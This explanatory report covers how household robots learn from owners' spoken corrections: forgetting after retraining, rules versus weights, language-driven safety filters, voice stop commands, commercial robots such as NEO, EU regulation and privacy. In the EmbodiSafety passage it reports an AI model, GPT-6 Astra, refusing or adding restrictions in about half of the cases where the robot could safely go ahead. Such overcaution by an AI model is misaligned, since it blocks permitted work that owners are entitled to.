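Suppose a robot arm carries cups successfully 90% of the time just after learning the task, 80% after learning a second task, and 70% after a third. The two later rates average 75%, so forgetting is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A negative number would mean that later training improved the old skill.

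Forgetting was severe, at 0.56 to 0.76, when the VLAs trained only on each new task. Mixing in 20% of the old data, a technique called experience replay, reduced average forgetting to −0.02 for π0 and 0.03 for GR00T. Three smaller networks with no earlier training averaged 0.13 to 0.25 with the same amount of old data. With 2% of the old data, or 100 recorded moments per task, the VLAs' forgetting was about 0.1 to 0.2, and with 0.2% they forgot nearly everything.

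These experiments added whole tasks taught by demonstration, so they don't show how much harm a few corrections would do. A small amount of new data could do less damage, or the network could fit it too closely. The experiments do support training on old and new data together, as OLAF, *Yell At Your Robot* and CoachSI all do. To do this, a robot that learns at home would need to store a sample of its maker's data or send the corrections to the maker for training. Freezing the low-level policy, as Shi and colleagues did, also protects the robot's movement skills, although the high-level policy could still forget when to use them.

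The researchers also found that a skill could seem lost when much of it was still in the network. A few steps of further training on the old task restored it. A robot that has forgotten how to fold towels may therefore be able to relearn quickly. But a mistaken correction might survive in the same way, and further training could hide it without removing it.

### Weights or written rules?

A written rule can take effect the next time the robot makes a plan, but training takes longer. OLAF's settings specified 500,000 updates to a network of only 19 million weights, and CoachSI used 3,000 updates on a much larger model. Once trained, though, the network is faster to run than a language model. Liu and colleagues put one decision at under 0.1 seconds for a typical movement network and 1 to 5 seconds for a language model queried over the internet. The language model's delay matters less if the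 robot consults its rules only before setting off.

Liu and colleagues also argue that weights generalise better than a library of stored rules. "Move to the left" is right only when the goal is on the left, and a network trained on the correction links it to what the camera showed. A library can record such conditions too, but only if the language model that writes the rule includes them. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches. On unfamiliar tasks, their fine-tuned model succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the original model when it was given relevant examples retrieved from the same training data. The language model they used dates from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of stored examples.

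A rule has an advantage for a single household's preference, because the owner may need to say only one sentence. Shi and colleagues collected hundreds of corrected segments for each task, and an owner who had to correct the robot about the laptop that often would probably stop asking it to carry coffee.

Rules are also much easier to inspect than a neural network. The owner can read "carry open drinks around electronics" and see that it covers phones. To find out whether a network has learned the same thing, someone has to put a phone on the table and watch, and even if the arm goes around the phone, it might not go around a tablet. People can partly inspect a high-level policy like the one in *Yell At Your Robot* because its commands are in plain words. They can see that the command is now to go left, but not whether the laptop is the reason.

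A correction is hardest to undo once it has been trained into the network's weights. The maker can restore a copy of the network from before the training, but that also removes everything the robot has learned since. To remove only the laptop correction, the maker would have to repeat the later training from that older copy without it, which is possible only if someone has kept the other corrections and their recordings.

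A robot could use both methods. Liang and colleagues describe a schedule in which the language model adapts to users' messages during the day and trains on the conversations at night. For the coffee arm, a cautious version would store the owner's correction as a rule immediately and train on it only after the rule had worked for some weeks. If the owner later replaced the laptop with a waterproof one, the stored rule would at least show which training examples to leave out.

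## Can spoken corrections keep a robot out of danger?

A correction stored as a rule or trained into a network makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't block the wrong one. That may be good enough when a mistake would only annoy the owner, but when it would injure somebody or ruin a laptop, the owner needs the correction to limit what the robot can do.

### Preferences and limits

A person will trade a preference against other things they want, such as speed. The coffee arm's reward function, for example, would still let it cross the laptop if the detour were long enough. But somebody who says "Don't point the knife at my daughter" means that the robot must never do it, however slow the alternative is. A safety limit like this rules out a situation entirely, even if the robot then can't finish its task.

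Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) point out in *From Words to Safety* that most language-guided robots treat safety as one more factor to weigh, or leave it out altogether. The speaker's wording gives some indication of whether a correction is a strict limit or a preference. Zamani, Beik Mohammadi and colleagues designed an early system that used this, described in *Learning Spatial Representation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration in Joint Manual Tasks*. A person drew areas on a shared table with a finger while telling a robot arm what to do there, and each area would get a value from 0 (free to enter) to 1 (fully restricted). "Absolutely do not touch my new smartphone here" would rank above a request to keep away "if possible", and if the arm could not do its job otherwise, it would relax the weakest restriction first. Tone is an unreliable guide to danger, though, because a polite owner might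 only say "please mind the candle" even though the candle could start a house fire.

### From a sentence to a forbidden area

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, turned sentences into strict limits for wheeled robots. Such a robot can map walls and furniture with its sensors, but an expensive rug looks like open floor. Their method works as follows:

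1. A person says, for example, "Don't drive over the rug."
2. A vision-language model called OWLv2, which finds objects from a description, draws a box round the rug in the camera image.
3. The software uses the camera's depth measurements to project the box onto a map of the floor.
4. It adds that area to the failure set, which already contains the walls and furniture.
5. It recomputes the set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid the failure set.
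6. While the robot drives, a safety filter leaves the ordinary planner in control until the robot is about to enter one of those states, then steers it away.

The fifth step matters because a robot may be unable to avoid the rug well before it touches it. Let $s$ be the robot's position and heading, and let $g(s)$ be its distance from the failure set, counted as negative inside. Leaving out outside disturbances, the set of doomed states is

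$$\mathcal{S}^\dagger = \{s : V(s) < 0\}, \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t)$$

For each way of driving $\pi$, the minimum is the closest the robot would ever come to the failure set. The maximum is this value for the way of driving that keeps the robot farthest away. If it is negative, the robot will end up on the rug whatever it does. Santos and colleagues also allow for the worst disturbance within a fixed bound, such as slipping tyres.

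Suppose a robot drives at a fixed 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. Its tightest circle has a radius of 1 ÷ 1 = 1 metre. If it is heading straight for a wide rug, it gets another metre closer while it turns through a quarter of that circle, so it must begin to turn at least 1 metre before the edge. At 90 centimetres it is still on bare floor but already in $\mathcal{S}^\dagger$. A robot that has already turned 30 degrees away gets only half a metre closer, so it can wait longer. Slowing down also helps, because at 0.1 metres per second, the lowest speed in the simulations, the radius shrinks to 10 centimetres.

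Computing $V$ means finding a value for every combination of position and heading, which is slow. Santos and colleagues therefore start from the previous solution. A new rug mostly changes the values near it, so the computer has much less to update. Even so, the update took 3 seconds in one of their tests.

### What changed with the wording

One simulated home had a workout area in the corner of the living room. When the instruction was to avoid the "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times its true size because OWLv2 had marked most of the room. In a hallway with a rug, the size was about right whether the person called the rug a carpet, a rug or an expensive rug.

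An owner would soon notice a protected area four times too large, because the robot would have hardly anywhere to go. An area 0.83 times the correct size is harder to notice, and it leaves at least 17% of the workout area unprotected. Santos and colleagues explain that their software ignores distant parts of the image, so the missing parts tended to be far from the robot and had little effect on its driving.

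The filter was then compared with a planner that received the same forbidden areas but treated them as a large penalty. In the living room, the planner collided with something. In the hallway, it slowed down, found no way round and drove over the rug. With the same words and detector, the filter kept the robot off the forbidden area in both rooms. It had to override the planner 24% of the time in the living room and 62% in the hallway.

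On a real robot told to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the filter again kept the robot out of the restricted area, and the robot reached its goal in 26.2 seconds. A planner with no information about the tape drove the robot through it and took 17.6 seconds. Santos and colleagues report only one outcome per method in each scene, so their results show that the filter can work but not how often it does.

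In nearly all these tests, the person gave the sentence before the robot set off, so it was an instruction, not a correction. In one set of runs, it came 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the drive. With the filter, the robot avoided the area in the first two cases, but at 12 seconds it was already too close to avoid it completely. At a steady 1 metre per second, a robot covers 3 metres during a 3-second update and needs another metre to turn. The owner would have to finish speaking while it was still 4 metres from the mat, and many living rooms are not much longer than that. Most of this problem would be avoided if the robot stopped and waited for the update.

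### What the guarantee covers

Unlike stored rules or retrained weights, the filter guarantees that the robot will never enter the failure set, provided the robot starts outside $\mathcal{S}^\dagger$, the computer finishes the update in time, and the robot's motion differs from the model's prediction by no more than the allowed disturbance. The guarantee holds however bad the planner is, so an engineer could put the filter around a neural network that nobody fully understands.

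But the guarantee applies to the area on the computer's map, which may not match the rug. If OWLv2 draws its box around the doormat, the filter will keep the robot off the doormat but not the rug. Santos and colleagues leave measuring the reliability of the model's boxes to future work. Their update also only adds areas, so a wrong box stays on the map, as does a correct one after somebody has rolled up the rug.

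### Limits on speed, and limits for arms

Some limits cover how a robot moves as well as where it goes. Feng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to translate each sentence into a short form with fields for the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum driving and turning speeds. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a speed limit around the sofa. A vague request such as "be quiet around the bed" becomes a distance, a speed limit or both.

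GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Feng and colleagues then tested the limits in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per sentence:

| Kind of limit | Robot respected it | Robot respected it and reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Don't go under something | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance from something | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near something | 93% | 90% |
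| Two limits at once | 93% | 73% |
| General warning, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% |

When a sentence simply named something to avoid, the robot avoided it every time. When Feng and colleagues substituted the detection method from Santos and colleagues' system, the robot did so in 70% of runs, and in 45% it couldn't reach its goal because the forbidden areas were too large. Much of the difference came from tracing an object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. However, the simulations assumed perfect sensors, and some of the percentages come from only ten runs.

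This flexibility means losing the formal guarantee. The filter checks only a sample of possible movements over a short period ahead, so it can miss a danger or a way to avoid one. Feng and colleagues argue that this rarely matters for a wheeled robot, which can stop within a few steps. A robot arm holding a full cup of coffee is harder to make safe, because stopping suddenly could spill it.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained for robot arms. One network uses the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" to predict whether the next movement would lead to a failure, and another proposes safer movements. In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block, the filter cut collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but success at the task fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe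 a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% to 6%.

The filter did respond to the words. When a controller deliberately steered the arm toward an object in the block scenes, the arm touched it 26% of the time if the sentence named it as an obstacle and 74% if it didn't. Collisions in the block task stayed at 46% even when the filter received the exact position of every object, so better vision alone would not have solved the problem. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the arm will stay within the limit.

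Spills are also hard to express as a distance. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether a named object had been knocked, moved or spilled. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures, and several models labelled nearly every image safe. For now, an engineer would do better to translate "Don't spill on the laptop!" into a measurable rule for the robot, such as keeping every open cup at least 40 centimetres from the laptop.

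### Dangers that nobody mentions

An owner can only set limits for dangers they think of. The person who warns the arm about the laptop has not told it to keep hot coffee away from a toddler. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for such common-sense limits, which are too numerous to list. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. If a robot already follows such limits, its owner only has to explain the ones specific to the household.

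Their test, ASIMOV, has a successor based partly on reports from hospital emergency departments. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models of the time picked the most likely injury from a written description in 92.3% of cases on average. When the models had to recognise dangers in video, accuracy dropped by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. The models also often broke limits stated in plain words, such as the most weight a robot could lift. When asked to point to objects that met these limits, they chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

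Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do about a danger. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models images of robots at work and had them choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, recover from a failure or call a human. An answer counted only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger and proposed a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

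GPT-6 Astra mostly erred on the side of caution. On single images, it held back or added restrictions in 49.2% of the cases where the robot could safely go ahead, but went ahead in only 4.6% of those that called for caution. It also often recognised a danger without handling it well. In sequences that required precautions, its proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the danger and chosen the right response. Owners of robots built on such models might spend less time warning them of danger than telling them it is safe to continue.

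These tests grade a model's answers, not a robot's movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) grades the movements of vision-language-action models and separates safety from task success. Its standard limits don't cover real spills or closeness to people, so it would not detect coffee spilled on a keyboard. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 categories, covering safety problems that arise from instructions, from what the robot sees, and from physical contact.

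### Can a spoken "stop" replace the button?

The owner can say "stop" from across the room or with both hands full, which is an advantage over a button on the robot. The main questions are how far the robot moves before the word takes effect and how often the word has no effect.

If a robot moves at speed $v$, the command takes effect after a delay $t$, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate $b$, the distance it travels is

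$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose a person needs 0.5 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to say "stop", and the software needs another 0.3 seconds to recognise the word. A full sentence might take 2 seconds to say, followed by a 3-second update like the one in Santos and colleagues' test. With brakes that slow the robot by 3 metres per second every second, the limit in Feng and colleagues' simulations, the distances are:

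| Command | Delay | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button already under the thumb | 0.5 s | 0.29 m | 0.67 m |
| Spoken "stop" | 1.1 s | 0.59 m | 1.27 m |
| Full sentence and filter update | 5.5 s | 2.79 m | 5.67 m |

A robot travels roughly twice as far before stopping when its owner gives a spoken command as when the owner presses a handheld button. Speaking would still be faster than crossing the room to press a button.

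These figures assume that a small program listens for the word and halts the motors directly. Sending the word through a large model could take much longer, and the delay is dangerous. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models that steered a robot through crowded simulated streets. There were 3.3 collisions per trip when the simulation paused while a model chose its next move and 40.7 when it kept running, although the robots completed about the same share of trips. About 84% of the collisions in the running version happened while a model was still choosing its next move. Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default increased collisions to 62 per trip. The instructions differed slightly between the paused and running versions, and a kitchen is less crowded than a busy street, so the exact ratio doesn't carry over to a home.

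The robot can also fail to recognise the word "stop". Noise can drown it out, and recognisers tend to make more errors with accents that are rare in their training data. Zamani and colleagues note that warnings under stress often depart from any agreed wording, as in "Be careful!", and mention software that detects anger in a voice quickly enough to trigger an emergency stop. A designer could have the robot halt at any shout, since an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than a missed one. But if shouts on television keep stopping the robot, its owner may turn the feature off.

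Safety standards require much more reliability than speech recognition is likely to provide. Jindal and colleagues name two standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, that grade safety functions by required reliability. ISO 13849-1 has five levels, based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level a, the lowest, allows less than one per 10,000 hours. If a household says "stop" once a day and the software misses one in a hundred, the robot fails to stop once every 2,400 hours on average. That is more than 400 times the rate allowed at level d and more than four times the rate at level a.

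A short laboratory test can't establish that kind of reliability. Even if a robot stopped correctly 30 times out of 30, its true failure rate could be nearly one in ten. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also calls for a physical device, such as a push-button or pull cord, that works at all times and overrides the machine's other functions. A spoken "stop" is therefore a useful addition to that device but can't replace it.

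Some robots also stop without being told. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Stopping when someone comes too close is a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

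### When the correction comes too late

If a cup is already tipping over onto a laptop, a spoken correction or a stop button will probably come too late to save the laptop. A robot that watched for danger could react earlier, but it would need to judge the timing well. Jindal and colleagues showed models videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds for the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a different test, of finding key moments such as when to stop pouring coffee. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre in 0.96 seconds.

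After an accident, a correction can still limit the damage. Cui and colleagues would let a robot recover by itself only if it has done no irreversible harm and has a workable way to fix the problem. An arm that has set a cup down too close to a laptop can move the cup. If coffee is running into the keyboard, the arm should call its owner. A late correction can also protect things the accident hasn't yet damaged. Santos and colleagues tested a wheeled robot with an instruction to avoid a coffee spill. Following that instruction would keep the robot from tracking coffee through the house.

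The robot can also treat the correction as a limit from the next day on, but by then it has already ruined a laptop. Burns or injuries to a child are unacceptable even once, so the maker has to build in the limits that apply in every home. The owner can add others on the day the robot arrives by showing it the rugs, the candles and the laptop before it carries anything.

The best time to correct a robot is after a near miss. If the arm passes 20 centimetres from the laptop without spilling, the owner can say "That was too close" and set the same limit as they would after an accident, without the damage. The owner has to be watching to say this, but a safety filter could record each time the robot comes close to its failure set and show the owner those moments later.

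## What do robots on sale learn from their owners, and what does the law allow?

Nearly all the methods described so far come from laboratories. People can now order a humanoid robot for their home, but what they say to it seems to have much less lasting effect than the research might suggest. Most of the lasting learning happens at the company that made the robot.

### NEO's spoken commands and remote teachers

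NEO, a home robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Mielnik expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators controlling them at first. *1X*, Contrary Research's company profile for investors, reports that the first consumer deployments have begun.

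Owners give NEO orders by voice or through an app. The basic actions it can do this way include opening doors, fetching things and switching lights on and off, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a press release, 1X describes an update for requests NEO has no examples of. One network generates images of the robot's future actions, and another works out the movements that would produce them. This process uses the owner's words for a single action and does not by itself store them, so an owner who says "Hold the glass lower" might have to say it again the next day.

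To teach NEO a more complex task, the owner must agree to let a human operator control the robot remotely and see the home through its cameras, the Jerusalem Post reports. The operator does the chore, and 1X uses the recordings to train its network, which TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* identifies as Redwood AI. remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot* quotes the company's explanation: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." The Chinese company Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need remote control while its robots are in training, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

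Central training works well for skills that every household wants, such as folding towels, but poorly for one owner's preferences, because a network trained on many homes needs some way to identify whose home it is in.

Remote operators also make demonstrations hard to judge. InsideEVs quotes a critic who objected that a person in another room had controlled NEO during every chore in one of its press demonstrations. A later video from 1X shows the robot packing a lunch box from a prompt. This is better evidence of autonomy, but it doesn't show how often the robot fails. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands were impressive but that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

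### What other robots do with spoken feedback

Physical Intelligence's software also runs on R-noid, a commercial workplace robot that uses it to pack orders and load boxes (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*). The table compares what the main companies have shown or sold.

| Robot or model | Status in late 2026 | What happens to a person's words |
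|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoids | Company trial in 30 rented homes | The robots worked without new training, so the trial didn't test learning from residents |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | Research model | In experiments, engineers recorded spoken coaching and trained a network on it |
| R-noid | Workplace product | It is unclear whether workers can teach it by speaking |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Model for robot developers | Developers adapt it with sets of examples, not with an owner's single remark |
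| Matic's robot vacuum | On sale, with voice control since August | It follows spoken instructions, which a remote server interprets |

The lasting correction that robot vacuum owners know best is the no-go zone, which they draw on a map in an app rather than speak aloud. Many vacuums offer this feature, and the robot stays out of the zone until the owner deletes it. The zone is a stored limit for one household, much like the one the coffee arm's owner wants. But it covers a fixed part of the floor, so it can't move with a laptop that is carried around the house.

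### The EU's rules for machines that change

Product safety law has mostly been written for machines that don't change after their makers test them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then a directive from 2006 remains in force.

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term and warns that it covers more than many technologists assume. The term clearly covers a robot that retrains its network at home. A cautious maker would assume that the regulation also covers a robot with a frozen policy and a growing library of rules, because the library changes the robot's logic.

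The control systems of such machines have to meet three requirements:

- They must not cause the machine to act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- They must allow software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, which the maker must keep for a year.
- They must make it possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays safe.

The first requirement lets a robot learn within limits its maker has set. The coffee arm could learn a new route across the table, but not one over the stove if the maker had left the stove out of its movement space. The third requirement concerns safety, so it doesn't give owners a right to teach preferences. It also doesn't require corrections to be spoken or to come from the owner.

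Two further rules limit what an owner can teach. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards the maker can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This explicitly includes changes during a learning phase.

If a self-evolving, machine-learning part performs a safety function, an outside body must help assess it. Makers can assess most other machines themselves, which gives them a reason to keep learning out of the safety system. A safety filter that used a neural network to add new limits from speech might need the outside assessment, while a robot that learned only how to fold towels probably would not.

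These rules may not cover every home robot, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is clearly excluded. A humanoid with Wi-Fi might be too, but the regulation's definitions don't settle what counts as a household appliance. None of these rules protects NEO's first customers, who are in the United States.

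### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, in the version shown in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A maker could therefore specify that its robot may learn new routes and grips, and would not need a new assessment each time the robot learned one.

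The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a few owners might teach their robots to hurry past people. If the maker then trains the next version on recordings of those movements, that version will hurry in every home.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these provisions apply to robots. It removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

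The list of provisions to be matched includes Article 15 but not Article 43. Leaving out Article 43 may matter little, because the Machinery Regulation already counts a modification as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The AI Act could still apply directly to a home robot outside the Machinery Regulation if the robot's AI counted as high-risk. The high-risk requirements for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so in December 2026 neither law's rules on learning machines yet apply to a robot on sale.

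EUROGIP reports that there are also no harmonised technical standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, treats a robot's wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, and this would include decisions it had learned. Makers can also use established rules on speed and distance, because a collision is equally harmful whether a programmer or an owner set the speed.

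### An owner asks the robot to hurry

Suppose a café uses a mobile version of the coffee arm, bought after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, and the café's owner tells it, "You can go faster around the customers." One established way to protect people is to keep the robot far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. Leaving out allowances for sensor error, the distance needed is

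$$S = v_h\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right) + vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The first term is the distance a person walking toward the robot at speed $v_h$ covers before the robot stops. The last two terms add up to the same stopping distance as for a spoken "stop", except that $t$ is now the robot's own reaction time. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the robot needs a gap of 0.52 metres when moving at 0.5 metres per second and 0.96 metres when moving at 1 metre per second.

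If the owner's correction doubled the robot's speed but the protective distance stayed at 0.52 metres, the robot could hit a customer before it stopped. The maker therefore has to set a fixed speed limit near people or have the safety controller recalculate the distance from the actual speed. No spoken correction should be able to switch off that protection.

Who answers for the result depends on how the robot came to move faster:

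- **The new speed is within the range the maker planned.** The maker answers for the robot's compliance, because its risk assessment should have covered that speed.
- **The new speed is dangerous, but the robot accepts it.** The maker still answers, because the control system should have refused the change. A café owner telling a robot to hurry is easy to foresee.
- **Somebody removes the speed limit by altering the software.** If the maker did not plan for this and the added danger calls for new protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, it is a substantial modification. Whoever carried it out takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, including a new assessment.

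A private person who makes such a modification to their own robot for their own use is exempt from the manufacturer's duties. National law could still require them to pay compensation for an injury.

Compensation is separate from compliance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats a product's ability to keep learning as relevant to whether the product is defective. If a defect and the owner's instruction together injure a customer, the maker can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the owner, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the owner afterwards.

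The Machinery Regulation requires logs of interventions and of safety software versions to be available for five years after each software upload. Without a record of the spoken correction and the setting it changed, the maker would find it hard to show whether a change was a planned adjustment or a fault.

### Who is listening, and who keeps the recordings?

A robot that responds to "Don't spill on the laptop!" has to be listening before its owner speaks. Smart speakers usually wait for a wake word, but few people would say one before an urgent correction. The software therefore has to process ordinary conversation to find the corrections in it. It could process the audio on the robot and delete it within seconds, or send all of it to a server.

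A robot can listen continuously without recording continuously, but NEO's remote sessions do send sound out of the home. Red Hot Cyber reports that operators can hear through the robot's microphones and see through its cameras, and finds it unclear who manages the data and how it is recorded. According to Captain Compliance, a light on NEO's ear shows when somebody is watching, but 1X's privacy policy has no section dedicated to what the robot records.

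According to remio, 1X promises several protections. The owner must approve a session before an operator takes control, and must consent before the company trains on their data. The owner can also set no-go zones, and the software can blur people in the picture. These measures protect images better than speech, because blurring a face doesn't disguise a voice. A microphone in the kitchen can also pick up an argument in the next room, even if that room is a no-go zone.

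TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called such learning awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to let NEO train in their home. Followers who choose to answer a poll don't represent all buyers, but the result suggests that a maker can't assume owners will consent.

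Security is also a concern, because a company that promises not to listen can still lose control of its robots. Fortune (2025) links to a report about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. The number of microphones in a home may also grow. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control the home.

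In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people, and the Digital Omnibus leaves that protection in place. A company needs a legal basis for using the recordings, and people can ask for a copy or, in many cases, for deletion. These rights also cover guests and children, who never accepted the robot's terms of sale. The Machinery Regulation requires safety logs but lets makers keep them only to show authorities that the machine complies, so makers can't use the requirement to justify collecting conversations for training.

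A maker could avoid much of the problem by storing a short text rule on the robot and discarding the audio. A rule such as "Keep drinks away from electronics" reveals much less about a household than a recording of the conversation it came from.

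## What should a robot do when the correction is wrong?

A stored rule such as "keep drinks away from electronics" can be wrong if the correction behind it was wrong, yet nearly every method described so far assumes that the person is right. *Knowing When to Yield* notes that research on correcting robots has mostly tested whether a robot can use a correction, and has rarely examined whether it should believe one. Thierauf and colleagues, whose robot arm took the soda off the plate, listed invalid corrections among the problems they had not solved.

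### How people get it wrong

People misremember where things are or say the wrong word, as when a participant said "coin" instead of "cone". They also give orders without knowing what is in front of the robot. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, a 2017 Scientific American article, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a distracted owner who sends a robot to the dining table with olive oil, then tells it to pour without realising that it is still beside the hot stove. In *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, published in The Conversation, Scheutz adds a forgetful owner who asks a robot to rewash clean clothes, and a driver who tells a car to back up while a dog is asleep behind it.

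Some speakers have no right to give the order. In another of the 2017 examples, an elderly woman falls asleep on a park bench, and a prankster sends her caretaker robot away to buy a pizza. Two people who both have the right to give orders can also want opposite things.

A robot can check a claim about where the salt is, but an instruction such as "Carry the cup lower" contains no factual claim to check. The robot might have a reason to object, such as a candle in the way, but it has no evidence that the owner is mistaken about what they want.

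### Accept, reject, look or ask

*Knowing When to Yield* presents a method for factual claims called GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration). The robot can accept a correction, reject it, look for itself or ask the speaker. GAVA picks the response with the lowest expected loss, which is the cost of a mistake times its probability, plus the cost of any looking or asking. If $\pi$ is the probability that the claim is true, the losses from accepting and rejecting it are

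$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1-\pi)\,C_{FA}, \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\,C_{TR}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of accepting a false claim and $C_{TR}$ the cost of rejecting a true one.

In one example, a simulated robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a speaker says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no information either way, so $\pi$ is 0.5. Either kind of mistake has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, assuming that either would show whether the claim is true. Looking therefore has the lowest expected loss, 0.15 less than asking. The robot goes to the cabinet, opens it and finds only a glass bottle and a plate, so it rejects the claim.

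Asking is less worthwhile when the speaker is unreliable. In later tests, the penalty was 1 for an action, 1.75 for a question and 6 for a mistake. Guessing straight away led to an average penalty of 3. Suppose the robot asks first, and the person gives a usable answer 70% of the time, with 90% of those answers right. The question adds 1.75. There is a 30% chance that the robot still has to guess, which adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.90, and a 7% chance that it follows a wrong answer, which adds 0.07 × 6 = 0.42. The total is 3.07, slightly worse than guessing straight away. Walking over to look has a penalty of only 1 or 2.

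### What GAVA saved

The researchers tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a household simulator that describes rooms and actions in text. They produced 972 corrections from 162 starting points. Each starting point had a true claim about an object's location and a matching false one, with neutral, doubtful and authoritative versions of both.

GAVA judged every claim correctly, but so did a robot that always looked, because the simulator lists everything in a cabinet once it is open. A useful comparison therefore has to consider how much effort each method takes. GAVA saved the most effort when it had prior knowledge of where objects usually are. The researchers counted object locations in the simulator's training data and set

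$$\pi = \frac{n+1}{n+n'+2}$$

where $n$ is how often the object appeared in the place the speaker named, and $n'$ how often it appeared in the alternative. If the counts for saltshakers were 19 and 1, $\pi$ would be 20/22, or about 0.91. With a mistake costing 6, accepting the claim would have an expected loss of 0.55, so the robot would believe the speaker and save itself the trip.

In 340 trials, this prior knowledge lowered the average total cost, which includes a penalty for mistakes, by 0.42 compared with GAVA without it, or a little under half an action per trial. The researchers then froze every setting and repeated the test on 308 trials from other starting points in the same simulator, where the reduction was 0.52. Compared with always looking, the reductions were 0.49 in the first set and 0.58 in the second. The robot made four factual errors in each set.

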